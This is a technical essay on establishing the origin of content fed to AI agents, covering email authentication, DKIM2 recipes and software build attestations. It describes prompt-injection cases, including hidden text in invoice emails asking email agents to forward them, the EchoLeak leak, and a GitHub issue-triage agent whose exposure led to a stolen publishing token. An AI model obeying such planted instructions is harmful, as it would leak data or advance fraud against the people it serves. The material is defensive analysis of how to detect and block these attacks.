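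Citations also show origin, but they reach the user only after the model has answered, and in the Slack and Copilot cases they omitted the hostile source. The retrieval software could instead display its exact list of the passages it supplied, without involving the model. This list would be longer than a good set of citations, because some passages would not have influenced the answer, but an attacker couldn't remove entries by manipulating the model. Reddy and Gujral suggest a notice that an answer "includes external source", and the software could use the same list to decide when to show it.

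### One pasted paragraph

Suppose a company has a shared page of 40 paragraphs about its office move. The facilities manager owns the page and wrote most of it. In March, an assistant copies one paragraph into it from a removal firm's email. In April, a colleague corrects a spelling mistake. The page now lists the manager as its owner and the colleague as its last editor, and its version history shows that the assistant added the paragraph. The person at the removal firm who wrote the paragraph isn't listed anywhere on the page or in its history.

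A rule that goes by the page's owner would trust all 40 paragraphs, including the one from the removal firm. A cautious rule that distrusts any page containing outside text would reject the other 39 as well. It would reject a lot of pages, too. If 2% of all paragraphs came from outside and were scattered at random, the share of 40-paragraph pages with at least one would be 1 − 0.98⁴⁰, or about 55%. (Pasted text probably clusters on certain pages, which would make the real share lower.)

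Labels on individual paragraphs would suit these assistants better, because they often retrieve passages rather than whole pages. Software could compare successive versions of a page to find out which account added each paragraph, but this would trace the text only as far as the assistant. Tracing it further would require the editing software to record the source when text is pasted. It might be able to do this for text from a connected mailbox, but not for text that somebody retypes from a phone.

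Edits complicate the labels further. If the manager rewrites half of the pasted paragraph, the cautious rule still treats all of it as untrusted, even if the manager has phoned the removal firm, checked every detail and wants the agent to rely on it. The software could let the manager approve the paragraph, as long as it records this as an approval and keeps the removal firm as the source. Otherwise the next reader will think the manager wrote it.

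### Separating inside and outside sources

Reddy and Gujral propose to separate trusted from untrusted sources before the model sees either. They would sort sources into trust tiers and draw each answer from a single tier. By default, the assistant would use internal sources only. If t(d) is the tier of a document, this adds one condition to the retrieval rule:

D(u, q) = {d : d is relevant to q, u ∈ R(d), and t(d) = internal}

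The assistant would use outside content only when the user explicitly asked for it, and wouldn't combine it with internal content without authorisation. It would also need the user's consent before taking an external action, such as fetching something from an unfamiliar website. Reddy and Gujral argue that EchoLeak "fails by design" if the assistant never uses email from unknown outside senders to answer questions about internal projects.

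Single-tier answers work poorly for the many ordinary questions that need both tiers. An employee who asks whether a supplier has accepted the company's new price needs the supplier's email and the internal price list. They would have to ask two questions and compare the results, which is the sort of work they wanted the assistant to do. Reddy and Gujral accept that restricting outside communications could make Copilot ignore some relevant information. The Notion recruiter would lose even more, since the whole task was to update an internal tracker from an outsider's CV.

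Letting an assistant mix trusted and untrusted content whenever the user asks brings back part of the risk. Notion Mail's drafting assistant appeared to read only the Notion sources that a user mentioned, and PromptArmor agreed that this reduced its exposure. But if the user mentioned both a trusted and an untrusted page in one request, the untrusted page could still cause the trusted page's contents to leak. The user's permission to read both pages did not extend to letting the untrusted page's author decide what happened to the trusted page's contents.

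Nobody has measured how well the proposal works. Reddy and Gujral rate each defence against each step of the attack. They refer to "our tests", but they say in their limitations section that they ran no experiments, so the ratings are their judgement. They expect the internal-only default to stop an outside email from reaching internal data, but they rate it as failing against the automatic leak at the end. They expect limits on which websites the user's browser may contact to stop that leak, whoever wrote the instructions.

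That failing grade is hard to reconcile with "fails by design", unless it was given on the assumption that hostile text had reached the context by some other route. An employee could provide that route by copying the attacker's email into a page on the company's internal site. If the software assigns tiers by page, the text becomes internal and the assistant can retrieve it by default.

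## Forwarded email and the signatures meant to survive it

An external-sender flag could have kept the EchoLeak email apart from internal files, but the flag works only if the mail system can determine where a message came from. Originally, any server could put any address in the From line, which is ordinary text, and email had no way to check it. Engineers have since added checks on the sender's domain and have spent about a decade trying to keep those checks working when mail is forwarded.

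### What SPF, DKIM and DMARC check

An email has two sets of addresses. Mail servers deliver it using the envelope, which lists a sender and one or more recipients. The reader sees the From and To lines in the header. The two sets don't have to match, just as the name on a letterhead can differ from the return address on a paper envelope.

SPF (Sender Policy Framework) lets a domain's owner publish a list of the servers that may send its mail. The list is stored in DNS, the internet's public directory of domain names. The receiving server looks up the domain in the envelope sender's address and checks whether the server connecting to it is on the list.

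With DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail), the sending server signs hashes of the message body and of selected header fields. The domain's owner publishes the public key in DNS, so any later recipient can check the signature.

A fraudster can pass both checks with their own domain and still put someone else's address in the From line. DMARC (Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance) therefore requires at least one of the two checks to pass for the domain in the From line. It also lets the domain's owner publish a request for receivers to reject or quarantine mail that fails.

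Suppose Anna, who works for a supplier, emails a company's public address, and a rule there forwards her message to another mail system. That system receives the message from the company's server, which isn't on the supplier's SPF list, so SPF fails. Adams and Levine (2026) point out in *Reclassifying ARC as Historic* that the supplier can't realistically solve this by listing every forwarder, because it doesn't control them and often doesn't know who they are. Anna's DKIM signature still passes if the forwarding server doesn't change her message. But a mailing list typically adds a tag to the subject line and a footer to the body, which changes the hashes and breaks the signature.

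| Route | SPF for the supplier | DKIM for the supplier | DMARC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Straight to the recipient | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Forwarded without changes | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Through a list that adds a footer | Fail | Fail | Fail |

(Some forwarders put their own address in the envelope. SPF then passes for the forwarder's domain, but DMARC ignores this because Anna's domain is still in the From line.)

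Many mailing lists avoid failing DMARC checks by replacing the author's address in the From line with their own. *DKIM2 Best Practices* (Herr, 2026) recommends that forwarders keep doing this for domains that use DMARC. The message then passes, but the From line no longer identifies the person who wrote it.

### ARC and the missing reputation system

The Authenticated Received Chain (ARC) was an attempt to preserve the original authentication result. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops email standards, published it as an experiment in 2019 (RFC 8617). A forwarder that uses ARC checks SPF, DKIM and DMARC when a message arrives and records the results in a header field. It signs the message as it will be sent on, then adds a seal, a further signature that ties its record to those of earlier forwarders. If DMARC fails at the final destination, the recipient can still see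 that the message passed when it reached the first forwarder.

As with any attestation, the recipient has to trust the signer about that. ARC doesn't record what a forwarder changed, so an intact chain looks the same whether a mailing list added a footer or rewrote the whole message. ARC also doesn't reveal forwarders that don't take part in it.

Adams and Levine's April 2026 draft for the IETF would retire ARC by reclassifying it as "Historic". They report that it worked best inside single organisations and data centres, where operators used it to make sure nothing changed their messages between their own servers. Those operators already controlled every signer. On the open internet, a recipient needed a way to judge thousands of unfamiliar forwarders, and attempts to build a reputation system for them failed throughout the experiment. Even early adopters relied on allow lists of forwarders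 whose records they would accept.

These lists helped particular partners, but nobody could keep one up to date for every forwarder on the internet. They also gave attackers a reason to break into a listed forwarder, or to route mail through one that accepted almost anything. Receivers had no common policy on how many hops to honour or what to do with a broken chain, so different receivers could treat the same message differently.

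A signed record is only as reliable as its signer, which Adams and Levine put in a heading as "Signatures Are Not Trust". Their draft is a proposal, and its first version carried an expiry date of October 24, 2026. It gives no figures for any of this, but the lesson doesn't depend on how many operators tried ARC.

### A signature at every hop

DKIM2, the proposed successor to DKIM, records changes to a message as well as who handled it. Clayton, Chuang and Gondwana, who work for Yahoo, Google and the email company Fastmail, published version 09 of the draft, *DomainKeys Identified Mail Signatures v2 (DKIM2)*, on November 1, 2026.

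Suppose Anna, who works for a company's supplier, writes to a mailing list, which sends a copy to the company's office address. The supplier's server adds a Message-Instance header field, which contains a hash of the header fields and a hash of the body. It then adds a DKIM2-Signature field, which contains the envelope addresses, the time and a signature covering both new fields. The list's server adds another pair of fields.

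| Field | What the supplier's server adds | What the list's server adds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Message-Instance | Number 1, with hashes of Anna's original | Number 2, with hashes of the version that has a footer, and a recipe for undoing the change |
| DKIM2-Signature | Number 1, from anna@supplier.example to moves@lists.example | Number 2, from bounces@lists.example to office@company.example |

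When the message arrives, the company's server compares the addresses in the newest signature with those on the envelope. It verifies both signatures and checks that the sending domain in the second matches a recipient domain in the first, so that there is no gap in the route. Clayton and colleagues call this sequence a chain of custody. A message fails if any of its signatures was more than 14 days old on arrival.

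These rules are meant to stop replay attacks, in which somebody gets a reputable domain to sign one malicious message and then sends copies to huge numbers of people. Every copy verifies under the original DKIM, but DKIM2 requires whoever resends a message to sign as one of its handlers, using a key for the domain that received it. The rules also deal with old instructions, because the signature on a supplier's genuine request from last March will have expired by the time a fraudster resends it.

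### Recipes that undo changes

A recipe is a short set of instructions for turning the current version of a message back into the previous one. Suppose Anna's body has three lines:

```
The movers arrive on Friday.
Please label your boxes by Thursday.
Anna
```

The list's server appends a two-line footer:

```
--
You receive this because you joined the moves list.
```

It then records this recipe in its Message-Instance field:

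```
{"b":[{"c":[1,3]}]}
```

The letter b stands for the body, and c for copy. The recipe means "output lines 1 to 3", which drops the footer and restores what Anna sent. If B₂ is the body that arrived, r is the recipe, H is the hash function, and h₁ and h₂ are the body hashes in the two Message-Instance fields, the company's server checks that

H(B₂) = h₂ and H(r(B₂)) = h₁

The first equation shows that nobody has changed the body since the list signed it. The second shows that the recipe recovers the body the supplier signed. If the message passed through more hops, the server applies the recipes one at a time, starting with the newest.

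If the list had replaced Anna's second line, copying wouldn't be enough, because her words would no longer be in the message. The recipe would have to contain them, using a step marked d, for data:

```
{"b":[{"c":[1,1]},
      {"d":["Please label your boxes by Thursday."]},
      {"c":[3,3]}]}
```

Header fields have the same kind of recipe. When a mailing list tags the subject line or puts its own address in the From line, it has to record the old value so that a recipient can recover the original subject or the author's address.

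Unlike ordinary DKIM, this would let an agent's software label lines 1 to 3 in the footer example as the supplier's and lines 4 and 5 as the list's, much like the paragraph labels that a shared page would need. Labeling would be harder for the many emails that consist of encoded HTML. DKIM2 numbers the lines of the encoded text, so a small edit near the top can alter every line after it. The software would have to decode both versions and compare them.

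A recipe can also undo a change of any size. The list's server could replace all three of Anna's lines with its own text, put hers in the recipe, and leave her address in the From line. The message would still pass, because the server declared the change. Clayton and colleagues state that a pass doesn't show whether a declared change is benign. An agent that read the delivered body next to a verified From line would attribute the list operator's words to Anna. To prevent this, the agent's software could undo the recipes first and give the model only the original text. The draft similarly lets a receiver rebuild the original message and check it against the first signature alone.

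### Null recipes and unsigned fields

Sometimes a server can't or shouldn't recreate the earlier body. Herr's draft includes an argument from a mailing-list discussion about software that blacks out credit card numbers in outgoing mail. A normal recipe would restore the number, so the message would still carry what the software had removed. An antivirus gateway that removes a malicious attachment has a similar problem. For these cases, DKIM2 has a null recipe, `{"b":null}`, which indicates that the body changed and that nobody can rebuild the previous version from the message.

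The supplier's signature can still verify after this, because it covers the hash of the body and not the body itself. But nobody can check the new text against that hash, so the message doesn't count as fully verified and the recipient has to decide whether to trust the gateway. That may be reasonable if the recipient pays the gateway's operator to clean its mail. A later recipient without such a contract may refuse the message. Null recipes apply only to the body, so a server that changes a signed header field must always record the old value.

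DKIM2 leaves some header fields unsigned, including Received and Return-Path, which record the message's route, and Authentication-Results, where a receiving server notes the outcome of its checks. It also doesn't sign any field whose name starts with "X-", which mail systems use for their own purposes. Clayton and colleagues warn that anyone can add or remove these unsigned fields without detection, so they aren't safe to use for security decisions.

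An agent often reads a message long after delivery, when it may no longer have the envelope or a reliable record of the arrival time, so its software can't repeat all the checks. It needs the result that the company's server obtained on delivery, which is usually recorded in the Authentication-Results field. But a stranger can send an email with a forged pass already in that field, so the server would have to delete any such field arriving from outside before adding its own, or send its result to the agent's software separately.

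A chain can also have gaps. Herr expects senders to adopt DKIM2 gradually and advises them to sign with both versions in the meantime. Many messages will therefore pass through some servers that use DKIM2 and some that don't, and Herr's draft still has only a placeholder for how to detect this. A server can also discard all the DKIM2 fields and restart the numbering at 1, if it can sign for the address in the From line. A message with only one signature may therefore have passed through many servers before being signed.

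### What a verified domain tells an agent

Even so, these checks can greatly narrow down who could have written the message. Without them, anyone on the internet could have sent it with Anna's address on it. If DMARC passes, the sender must have been able to send mail for the supplier's domain. That might mean the supplier's 40 employees, the companies that send mail on its behalf, and anyone who has broken into one of their accounts. The checks can't confirm that Anna sent it, because the signature belongs to the domain, and the domain's owner has to stop one employee from sending as another.

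More parties can sign for a domain than its owner intends. By default, DKIM2 lets a subdomain sign for its parent domain, because many companies have given subdomains to the services that send their newsletters. A hosting platform that lets customers manage DNS records for their own subdomains would have to publish a "strict" setting, or a customer could send verified mail in the platform's name. Clayton and colleagues call the permissive default unfortunate, but they think anything else would disrupt too much existing mail.

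Attackers have also obtained genuine signatures from domains they didn't own. ITPro's *A flaw in Proofpoint’s anti-phishing platform allowed a hacker to send millions* describes spam sent through the servers of Proofpoint, which handles email security for large firms. The spam appeared to come from clients such as Disney and Coca-Cola, and it passed SPF and DKIM checks because Proofpoint's servers were authorised to send those clients' mail. Mascellino reports that the sample email from the phishing campaign Barracuda analysed came from a public-sector domain, which helped it get past filters that rely on the sender's reputation.

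A verified sender isn't necessarily entitled to give the agent orders, so the company also needs its own list of who may ask for what. Allow lists failed for ARC because the internet has too many forwarders, but a company with a dozen people entitled to instruct its agent could easily maintain one. The domain checks make it much harder to bypass such a list by forging an address.

### Forwarding by hand

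Clayton and colleagues define a forwarder as a mail server that passes messages on "in an automated, pre-determined, manner". When a person clicks Forward, the mail program instead creates a new message from that person, with the earlier email pasted into its body. The new message gets its own signature, numbered 1, from that person's domain.

If a colleague forwards Anna's email to the company's agent this way, every check correctly identifies the colleague's domain. Anna's name, her address and the date of her email are just text in the body, which the colleague could have edited. A rule that let colleagues instruct the agent would also let Anna instruct it, even if nobody forged anything.

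Someone who has never received an email from Anna can type the same quoted lines, and fraudsters do this on a large scale. Microsoft (2026) described a campaign of more than a million emails whose senders posed as chief executives and asked their companies' accounts departments to pay nearly $50,000. Each email included a made-up exchange between the chief executive and ServiceNow, a business software company. *Microsoft sees some new wrinkles in invoice-scam emails* (Smalley, 2026) dates the campaign to early August and reports that about 88% of its targets were American. The security company Sublime Security analyzed a similar message, in which the quoted thread mentioned a real executive at the target company but the email came from an unrelated Japanese domain.

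*Fake Email Thread Tricks AI Summarizer Without Hidden Text* (Ahmed, 2026) describes an invented email thread that misled a summariser without any hidden instructions. Checking the sender's real domain would have exposed the message, but an agent that summarises the conversation may give the quoted lines as much weight as the genuine header.

Two fairly simple measures would help. Many mail programs can forward a message as an attachment, which preserves its header fields and original signature. The agent's software could then verify that signature, but this wouldn't show whether the supplier had meant the message for this recipient. The company can also compare a quoted thread with its own mail archive. If the chief executive wrote to ServiceNow from the company's account, the archive should contain the email.

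### Email that becomes a ticket

Companies often send support mail to a ticketing system, which turns each message into a record with a requester, a subject and a description. Spam Resource (2025), a blog about email delivery, explains why such a system can't easily insist on DMARC. A company publishes a support address and automatically forwards its mail to a second address at the ticketing provider. Forwarding breaks SPF and can break DKIM, so a provider that rejected every message that failed DMARC would sometimes discard a real customer's request.

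If the provider accepts everything, anyone can write in as anyone else. KrebsOnSecurity (2025) received thousands of messages in rapid succession from the ticketing platform Zendesk, in the names of hundreds of its customers, including Discord and The Washington Post. They were notices about newly created tickets, and the abusers had chosen the subject lines. Researchers have also used a forged sender address to make a support chatbot treat them as a real customer, according to Heaton (2026), in *Your chatbot can email people on your behalf. Who checked that?*

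Converting a genuine email into a ticket can also discard the evidence that it is genuine. If the ticket stores only the From address and body text, an agent that reads it has no signature to verify and no record of whether anyone verified one. The same happens when a workflow copies an email into a spreadsheet row. A DKIM2 recipe can't help, because it describes changes from one email to another, and a ticket or spreadsheet row isn't an email.

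The best place to check the message is the company's own mail server, before the first forwarding step. The server could pass the verified domain to the ticketing system, which would store it in a field that the sender can't write to. ARC could carry that result today, since the provider needs to trust only one forwarder, which belongs to its customer. Adams and Levine discourage new uses of ARC, but they accept existing ones in controlled settings where the parties have agreed what to trust. A separate signed statement about the conversion, like the attestations used for software builds, could do the same for a spreadsheet row.

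### The invoices of October 2026

On October 22, 2026, Sublime Security observed an invoice fraud aimed at both people and their email agents. The company's report, dated October 26, is listed under recent research on its *Shut down prompt injection attacks targeting AI email agents and tools*. *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) gives a fuller account.

The emails went mainly to financial controllers, the people who oversee a company's accounts. They contained invoices for around $88,000 that appeared to come from a North American cybersecurity company, and they offered a 10% discount that would soon expire. The sender posed as a founder or chief executive of the recipient's company and fabricated a chain of replies to make the invoice look like part of an ongoing conversation. The emails also included a request, hidden from human readers, for any email agent to forward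 the message and its PDF to an accounts payable address.

Sublime tried the emails on several models. Some never mentioned the hidden text, some included it in their summaries, and some identified it as an injection and recommended reporting the message. Trent doesn't report that any model forwarded the email or that any company paid. Sublime sells protection against such attacks. The campaign is still better evidence that criminals now write for email agents than a laboratory demonstration would be, but it doesn't show that the method makes them money.

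If an agent had obeyed the forwarding request, the fraudster's invoice would have gained a real internal sender, which a forged header could not provide. The original email came from outside the company, and Sublime's software treated the lack of earlier contact with the sender as a warning sign. The forwarded copy would have been a new message from the controller's own mailbox. It would have passed SPF, DKIM and DMARC for the company's domain, and under DKIM2 it would have started a new chain with the company as first signer. The accounts department, or an agent working there, would have received the invoice from a senior colleague, with nothing in the header to connect it to the outside sender.

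Trent recommends limiting which agents can forward mail and phoning the supplier to confirm any change of bank details. An agent that must forward invoices could send each one as an attachment, with the original header fields intact and a notice from the mail software that the invoice came from outside the company. That would give accounts payable a reason to phone the supplier about these invoices too.

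## Build records and attestations in software supply chains

A DKIM2 recipe works because a mailing list makes small changes to a message, and the recipient can undo them. Software changes far more between author and user. A build turns the source code that programmers write into a package, the file that people install. It may compile the code, compress it or merge hundreds of files into one, and nobody can reverse those steps to recover the source. The build system can instead sign an attestation about the steps it ran.

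### How a package can differ from its source

Anyone can review open-source code, but most users install packages from a registry, such as npm for JavaScript or PyPI for Python, and never look at the source. Projects usually build their own packages and upload the results. The registry therefore has no authoritative record of how each package was built, as Solarin, Kalu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reproducibility is Not Enough*.

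An attacker can distribute a malicious package in two ways without changing its public source code, so reviewing that code won't reveal the attack. In a build compromise, the attacker tampers with the tools or machines that produce the package. In a publishing compromise, the attacker steals an upload credential and publishes their own package.

### From a commit to an installed file

Simon Willison maintains the Python package llm. Version 0.18a0 was among the first to have an attestation on PyPI, and Willison published the details.

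The process starts with a commit, a saved state of the source code identified by a hash. GitHub Actions, which runs automated workflows on GitHub's machines, ran llm's publishing workflow. The workflow built the package from the commit and uploaded it to PyPI with a statement in the format of in-toto, an open standard for attestations. In-toto's *Statement layer specification* defines the statement's fields.

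| Field | Purpose | Value for llm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Statement type | Identifies the version of the format | in-toto Statement, version 1 |
| Subject | Names the file and gives its hash | llm-0.18a0-py3-none-any.whl, with a SHA-256 hash that starts dde98995 |
| Predicate type | Identifies the kind of claim | PyPI publish attestation, version 1 |
| Predicate | Holds any details of the claim | Depends on the predicate type |

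A publish attestation records little more than which workflow published a file. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a specification for securing software production, provides a fuller predicate. According to *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026), this predicate covers the builder's identity, the build instructions and parameters, and the hashes of the other packages used in the build.

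Someone then has to sign the statement. If Willison kept a private key for this, a thief who copied it could sign malicious packages until somebody noticed. Sigstore, a public signing service, avoids long-lived keys:

1. GitHub gives the running workflow a short-lived identity token, which names the repository, the workflow file and the branch or tag.
2. The signing software creates a new pair of keys and shows Sigstore the token. Sigstore issues a certificate that links the public key to the workflow for a few minutes.
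3. The software signs the statement and throws the private key away.
4. Sigstore adds the signature to Rekor, a public log that anyone can search.

The certificate expires long before most people install the package, but the log entry shows that the signature existed while the certificate was valid. A project can also search the log for signatures that somebody else has made in its name.

A careful installer would make four checks before running the file. It would compare the file's hash with the one in the attestation's subject, verify the signature with the key in the certificate, and confirm that the log entry dates from the few minutes when the certificate was valid. It would also check that the repository and workflow named in the certificate are the ones expected for llm. An attacker can pass the first three checks with a package built in their own repository. Only the fourth would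 stop them, and it requires the installer to have the expected repository and workflow in advance.

The identity token can also replace the upload password, an arrangement called trusted publishing. GitHub (2025) announced that, with this in place, npm would accept a package only from the workflow its owner had authorised. However, the OpenJS Foundation, which supports JavaScript projects, warns that people with direct access to a package can still publish with an ordinary token, and that someone who takes over an account can turn trusted publishing off.

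### What the SLSA levels guarantee

SLSA 1.2, the current version, has two tracks. The *Build* track grades how hard it is to interfere with a build or forge its record.

| Build level | Requirement | Protects against |
| --- | --- | --- |
| L0 | None | Nothing |
| L1 | A record of how the project built the package | Honest mistakes, such as building from the wrong commit |
| L2 | A hosted build platform generates and signs the record | Changes to the package after the build |
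| L3 | The platform also isolates builds from each other and keeps signing secrets away from the build's own steps | Interference during the build |

At L1, the build record may be unsigned, and SLSA calls it "trivial to bypass or forge". At L2, forging it takes a deliberate attack, though possibly an easy one. SLSA (2026) explains the step to L3 as a change in whom the user has to trust. At L2, the user has to trust every developer who can influence the build, because any of them could compromise it, while at L3 the user trusts the platform instead. Some of that trust can shift to other people, though. GitHub's current route to L3 has developers call a shared workflow, and whoever controls that workflow can affect every project that uses it.

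The Source track covers what happened before the build. Its records can show who made a commit, whether anyone reviewed it and whether the repository's protections were switched on. Without these records, even an isolated L3 build would package malicious code that a careless reviewer had approved.

### Nx and the missing provenance

On August 26, 2025, attackers published malicious versions of Nx, a set of developer tools with about six million weekly installs. The packages searched users' computers for sensitive data and posted it publicly. Strumpflohner explains in *S1ngularity*, the project's own account, that the attackers had exploited a weakness in one of Nx's GitHub workflows to steal its npm publishing token. They then uploaded the packages without going through Nx's release process.

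The malicious versions of Nx's packages lacked the provenance that the genuine ones had. The developers noticed this and concluded that the packages hadn't come from their own build system, so they could start their investigation from a stolen token. But npm still let people install the malicious versions, which stayed available for four hours.

Provenance can only go missing from a project that normally has it, and many projects have none. Solarin and colleagues examined npm, PyPI and the main registries for Rust and Ruby, and found attestations on the latest release of only 2.0% to 6.6% of packages, depending on the registry. Actively maintained packages have provenance more often. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *A Difference Without a Distinction*, sampled npm packages with at least four releases in about two and a half years, and found signed provenance on 51.4% of the popular ones and 25.9%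 of a random selection. PyPI (2025) reports that 17% of uploads to its registry in 2025 included an attestation and that more than 50,000 projects used trusted publishing.

Enforcement is rarer still. In November 2025, pnpm, a program that installs npm packages, introduced an optional rule that blocks a release if the evidence of its origin is weaker than that of an earlier release of the same package. Releases from a trusted publisher rank highest, followed by releases with provenance, then releases with neither. Santos-Grueiro found 4,516 public GitHub repositories that had turned the rule on.

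When Santos-Grueiro applied the rule to reconstructed attacks, it flagged all eight malicious releases of the main nx package. A version that compared each release only with the one before it would have flagged the first and missed the other seven, because each of those followed a release that also lacked provenance.

In 12 incidents involving stolen credentials, pnpm's rule flagged 17 of 41 malicious releases. All 17 belonged to packages that had published provenance or similar evidence before the attack. Santos-Grueiro estimates that the attackers could have got 15 of the 17 past the rule by adding evidence. For 13 of those, genuine provenance from the attacker's own repository would have been enough, because the rule checks whether a release has provenance but not whether that provenance names the right repository.

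Comparing a release's whole signing identity with those of earlier releases raised an alert for 75.8% of packages with at least two signed releases. The identity includes the branch or tag, which often changes for innocent reasons. Leaving out the branch and tag cut the share of packages with alerts to 13.9%.

pnpm's rule has false alarms of its own. In 2023, a maintainer of semver, a package with about a billion weekly downloads, fixed a vulnerability in an old version and published the fix by hand. Newer versions already had provenance, so pnpm refuses the fix as a "possible package takeover". When Santos-Grueiro tried to install the 1,000 most popular npm packages with the rule turned on, 16 failed, 14 of them because of this one release. Of the repositories that had enabled the rule, 37.1% had added exceptions to it.

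Waiting to install new releases worked better on the reconstructed attacks. A strict rule against installing anything less than a day old would have blocked 36 of the 41 malicious releases, regardless of their provenance, because somebody usually found and removed them within hours.

### Valid provenance from a hijacked build

Missing provenance can reveal the use of a stolen token, but it can't reveal an attacker who compromises the build. The Python package ultralytics suffered both kinds of attack in December 2024. According to PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024), the attacker first tampered with a cache, the files that a workflow keeps to speed up later runs, and the project's real workflow published malicious releases with attestations. For the second round, the attacker used an old upload token that nobody had revoked. Those releases were detectable because they had no attestations.

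The attestations on the first round helped investigators but did not protect users. They showed that the malicious code must have entered through the repository or the build, so investigators didn't have to look for a stolen token.

The same thing happened on a larger scale on May 11, 2026, when an attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages from TanStack, a family of JavaScript libraries. TanStack's *Postmortem* traces the attack to a proposed code change, which anyone on GitHub can submit. A workflow automatically ran the proposed code and saved files to a cache that the release workflow later reused. The attacker's code then ran inside the release build, where it took the workflow's identity token and published the packages itself, without needing an npm token.

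The resulting provenance correctly named TanStack's repository, release workflow and main branch, so a check against the expected builder would have passed. According to SLSA, npm's provenance reaches only L2, though several reports described the packages as having valid L3 attestations. L2 doesn't require builds to be isolated from each other. A platform that met L3 would have stopped the poisoned cache from reaching the release.

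One anomaly was visible outside the attestations. New packages appeared on npm even though both release runs had failed their tests and therefore skipped the workflow's normal publishing step. According to SLSA, an alert for packages published during failed runs could have caught this within minutes. TanStack had no such alert and learned of the attack from an outside researcher about 20 minutes after it began. It considers itself lucky that the malicious code broke the tests, because a more careful attacker might have gone unnoticed for hours longer.

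TanStack was not an isolated case. In a census of npm malware, Santos-Grueiro counted 119 malicious versions of 46 packages that attackers had sent through the projects' own trusted publishers, and pnpm's rule flagged none of them.

### Cline and the agent that read public issues

In the case of Cline, an AI coding agent that developers install from npm, the outside text reached an AI agent first. Cline's *Postmortem* (2026) describes the sequence of events.

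| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| December 21, 2025 | Cline adds a workflow in which Claude sorts incoming issues, the public reports that users file on GitHub |
| January 1, 2026 | The security researcher Adnan Khan privately reports that the workflow is vulnerable to prompt injection |
| February 9 | Khan publishes the finding, and Cline removes the workflow within 30 minutes |
| After the disclosure | Cline replaces its exposed credentials but deletes the wrong npm token, so the exposed one still works |
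| February 17 | Someone uses that token to publish version 2.3.0 |

Any GitHub user could open an issue, and the agent that read it could run commands. The agent's workflow was granted permission only to read the repository and write to issues, but it shared a cache with the nightly release workflow, which held the publishing credentials. By the union rule, everyone with a GitHub account was a possible writer of the agent's context and, through the cache, of Cline's releases. Someone reviewing either workflow's permissions alone would not have seen this.

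The attacker probably got in through the agent. The sequence of events shows that the weakness exposed the token and that someone later used it, but not who took the token or when.

Version 2.3.0 was available for about eight hours. Its only change was a script that installed OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source AI agent, without the user's consent. The Hacker News reports that Cline's extensions for code editors were unaffected. Cline maintains that nobody received malicious code, while OSV's *MAL-2026-1380* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability database, classifies the package as malicious. That disagreement doesn't matter for a check on origin, because Cline hadn't authorised the release.

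Cline moved its npm publishing to GitHub's identity tokens after the attack. That removes the long-lived token that someone misused, but TanStack already published this way, and an attacker there took the temporary identity instead. To protect against that kind of theft, Cline also has to keep outsiders' text and files away from the release build.

GitHub has since made that easier. Ose and Steindler (2026), in *阻断针对npm和GitHub Actions的供应链攻击*, a Chinese version of a GitHub blog post, list read-only caches for untrusted workflows, which address the attack route used in both the Cline and TanStack cases. They also describe staged publishing, in which a person approves each new version with a second factor. A third change is a version of npm that doesn't run install scripts by default, which would have kept the script added to Cline from running.

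### Rebuilding a package to check it

Even if a hijacked build produces valid provenance, an independent party can build the same source on a clean machine and compare the results. SLSA recommends this as a complement to provenance, since a poisoned cache on the original platform wouldn't affect the second build.

Solarin and colleagues tried to rebuild 34,005 packages from four registries using only public information. They counted a rebuild as a match if it was identical to the published file, held the same files in different packaging, or differed only in parts that don't run, such as documentation. Depending on the registry, they completed rebuilds for 49.1% to 74.7% of packages without attestations. Of the completed rebuilds, 52.9% to 87.4% matched.

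Multiplying the two rates for each registry gives the share of sampled packages that could be verified, which was about 65% for Rust and 27% for npm. The shares for all packages are lower, because the sample left out packages with no link to public source code.

When a rebuild doesn't match the original, the cause is rarely an attack. In one case, the original build used version 3.2.3 of a tool and the rebuild used version 3.2.6, which generated different files. Provenance often doesn't record such details. Some workflows also edit the source before building it, but the provenance records the commit that started the workflow. Solarin and colleagues compared rebuilds of the same packages with and without the recorded provenance and found that using it raised the verified share by at most 3.6 percentage points.

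### Applying this to an agent's context

An automation chain could use the same kind of record. Suppose a converter turns Anna's email into a support ticket. The converter could sign a statement whose subject is the hash of the ticket's text. The statement's predicate would give the hash of the email, the domain that the mail server verified, and the version of the conversion code. Before the agent read the ticket, its software could check the ticket's hash and the signature, and confirm that the signer was the company's converter.

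The converter or the platform that runs it should make this record, not the agent or the person who supplies the text. PyPI lets maintainers generate attestations by hand but advises against it (PyPI, 2024). An agent's account of its own sources is even less trustworthy, as Slack AI's incomplete citations showed.

L3's isolation rule matters here too. If an agent can run commands on the machine that holds the signing key, a stranger's text might lead it to sign a false record, and the signature would verify. Separate software should hold the key and observe which inputs the agent received. As with ARC, the record is still only as reliable as its signer.

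Software also has to check a record early enough to prevent harm. Nx's missing provenance helped investigators, but it didn't protect anyone whose installer failed to check for it. For an agent, that check belongs just before a sensitive tool runs.

Even with good records and a strict check, an agent faces harder conditions than an installer.

| | Software build | Agent run |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inputs | A commit and a list of other packages, which a project can fix in advance | Whatever the search, mailbox and tools return at that moment |
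| Expected origin | Usually one repository and one workflow | Many sources, often including strangers |
| Use of the output | Many people install the same file | One agent may use the context once |
| Independent repetition | Feasible for many packages | Feasible for copying and most file conversion, but not for a model's summary |

The first difficulty is knowing which origin to expect. An unfamiliar signer on a release of llm is suspicious because almost every genuine release should come from one workflow, but a sales agent normally receives messages from unfamiliar senders. Even a familiar signer doesn't guarantee that content is safe, since TanStack's malicious packages had accurate provenance. A signed prompt would have the same weakness if someone had taken over the signer's account.

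People also bypass the expected route for good reasons. The semver maintainer who published a fix by hand resembles the colleague who pastes a supplier's answer into a shared page. A rule that accepts only content with a complete record would reject both, and if this happens often, people will add exceptions. Santos-Grueiro found 290 repositories that exempted whole packages from pnpm's rule. Exempting one reviewed version is much safer, because exempting a whole package also exempts any future malicious release of it.

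Waiting a day to install new packages worked well because security researchers examine popular packages as soon as they appear and warn everyone else. A similar delay would do little for a company's agent, because nobody outside the company will examine an email that only the agent received. The customer who sent the email may also want an answer the same morning.

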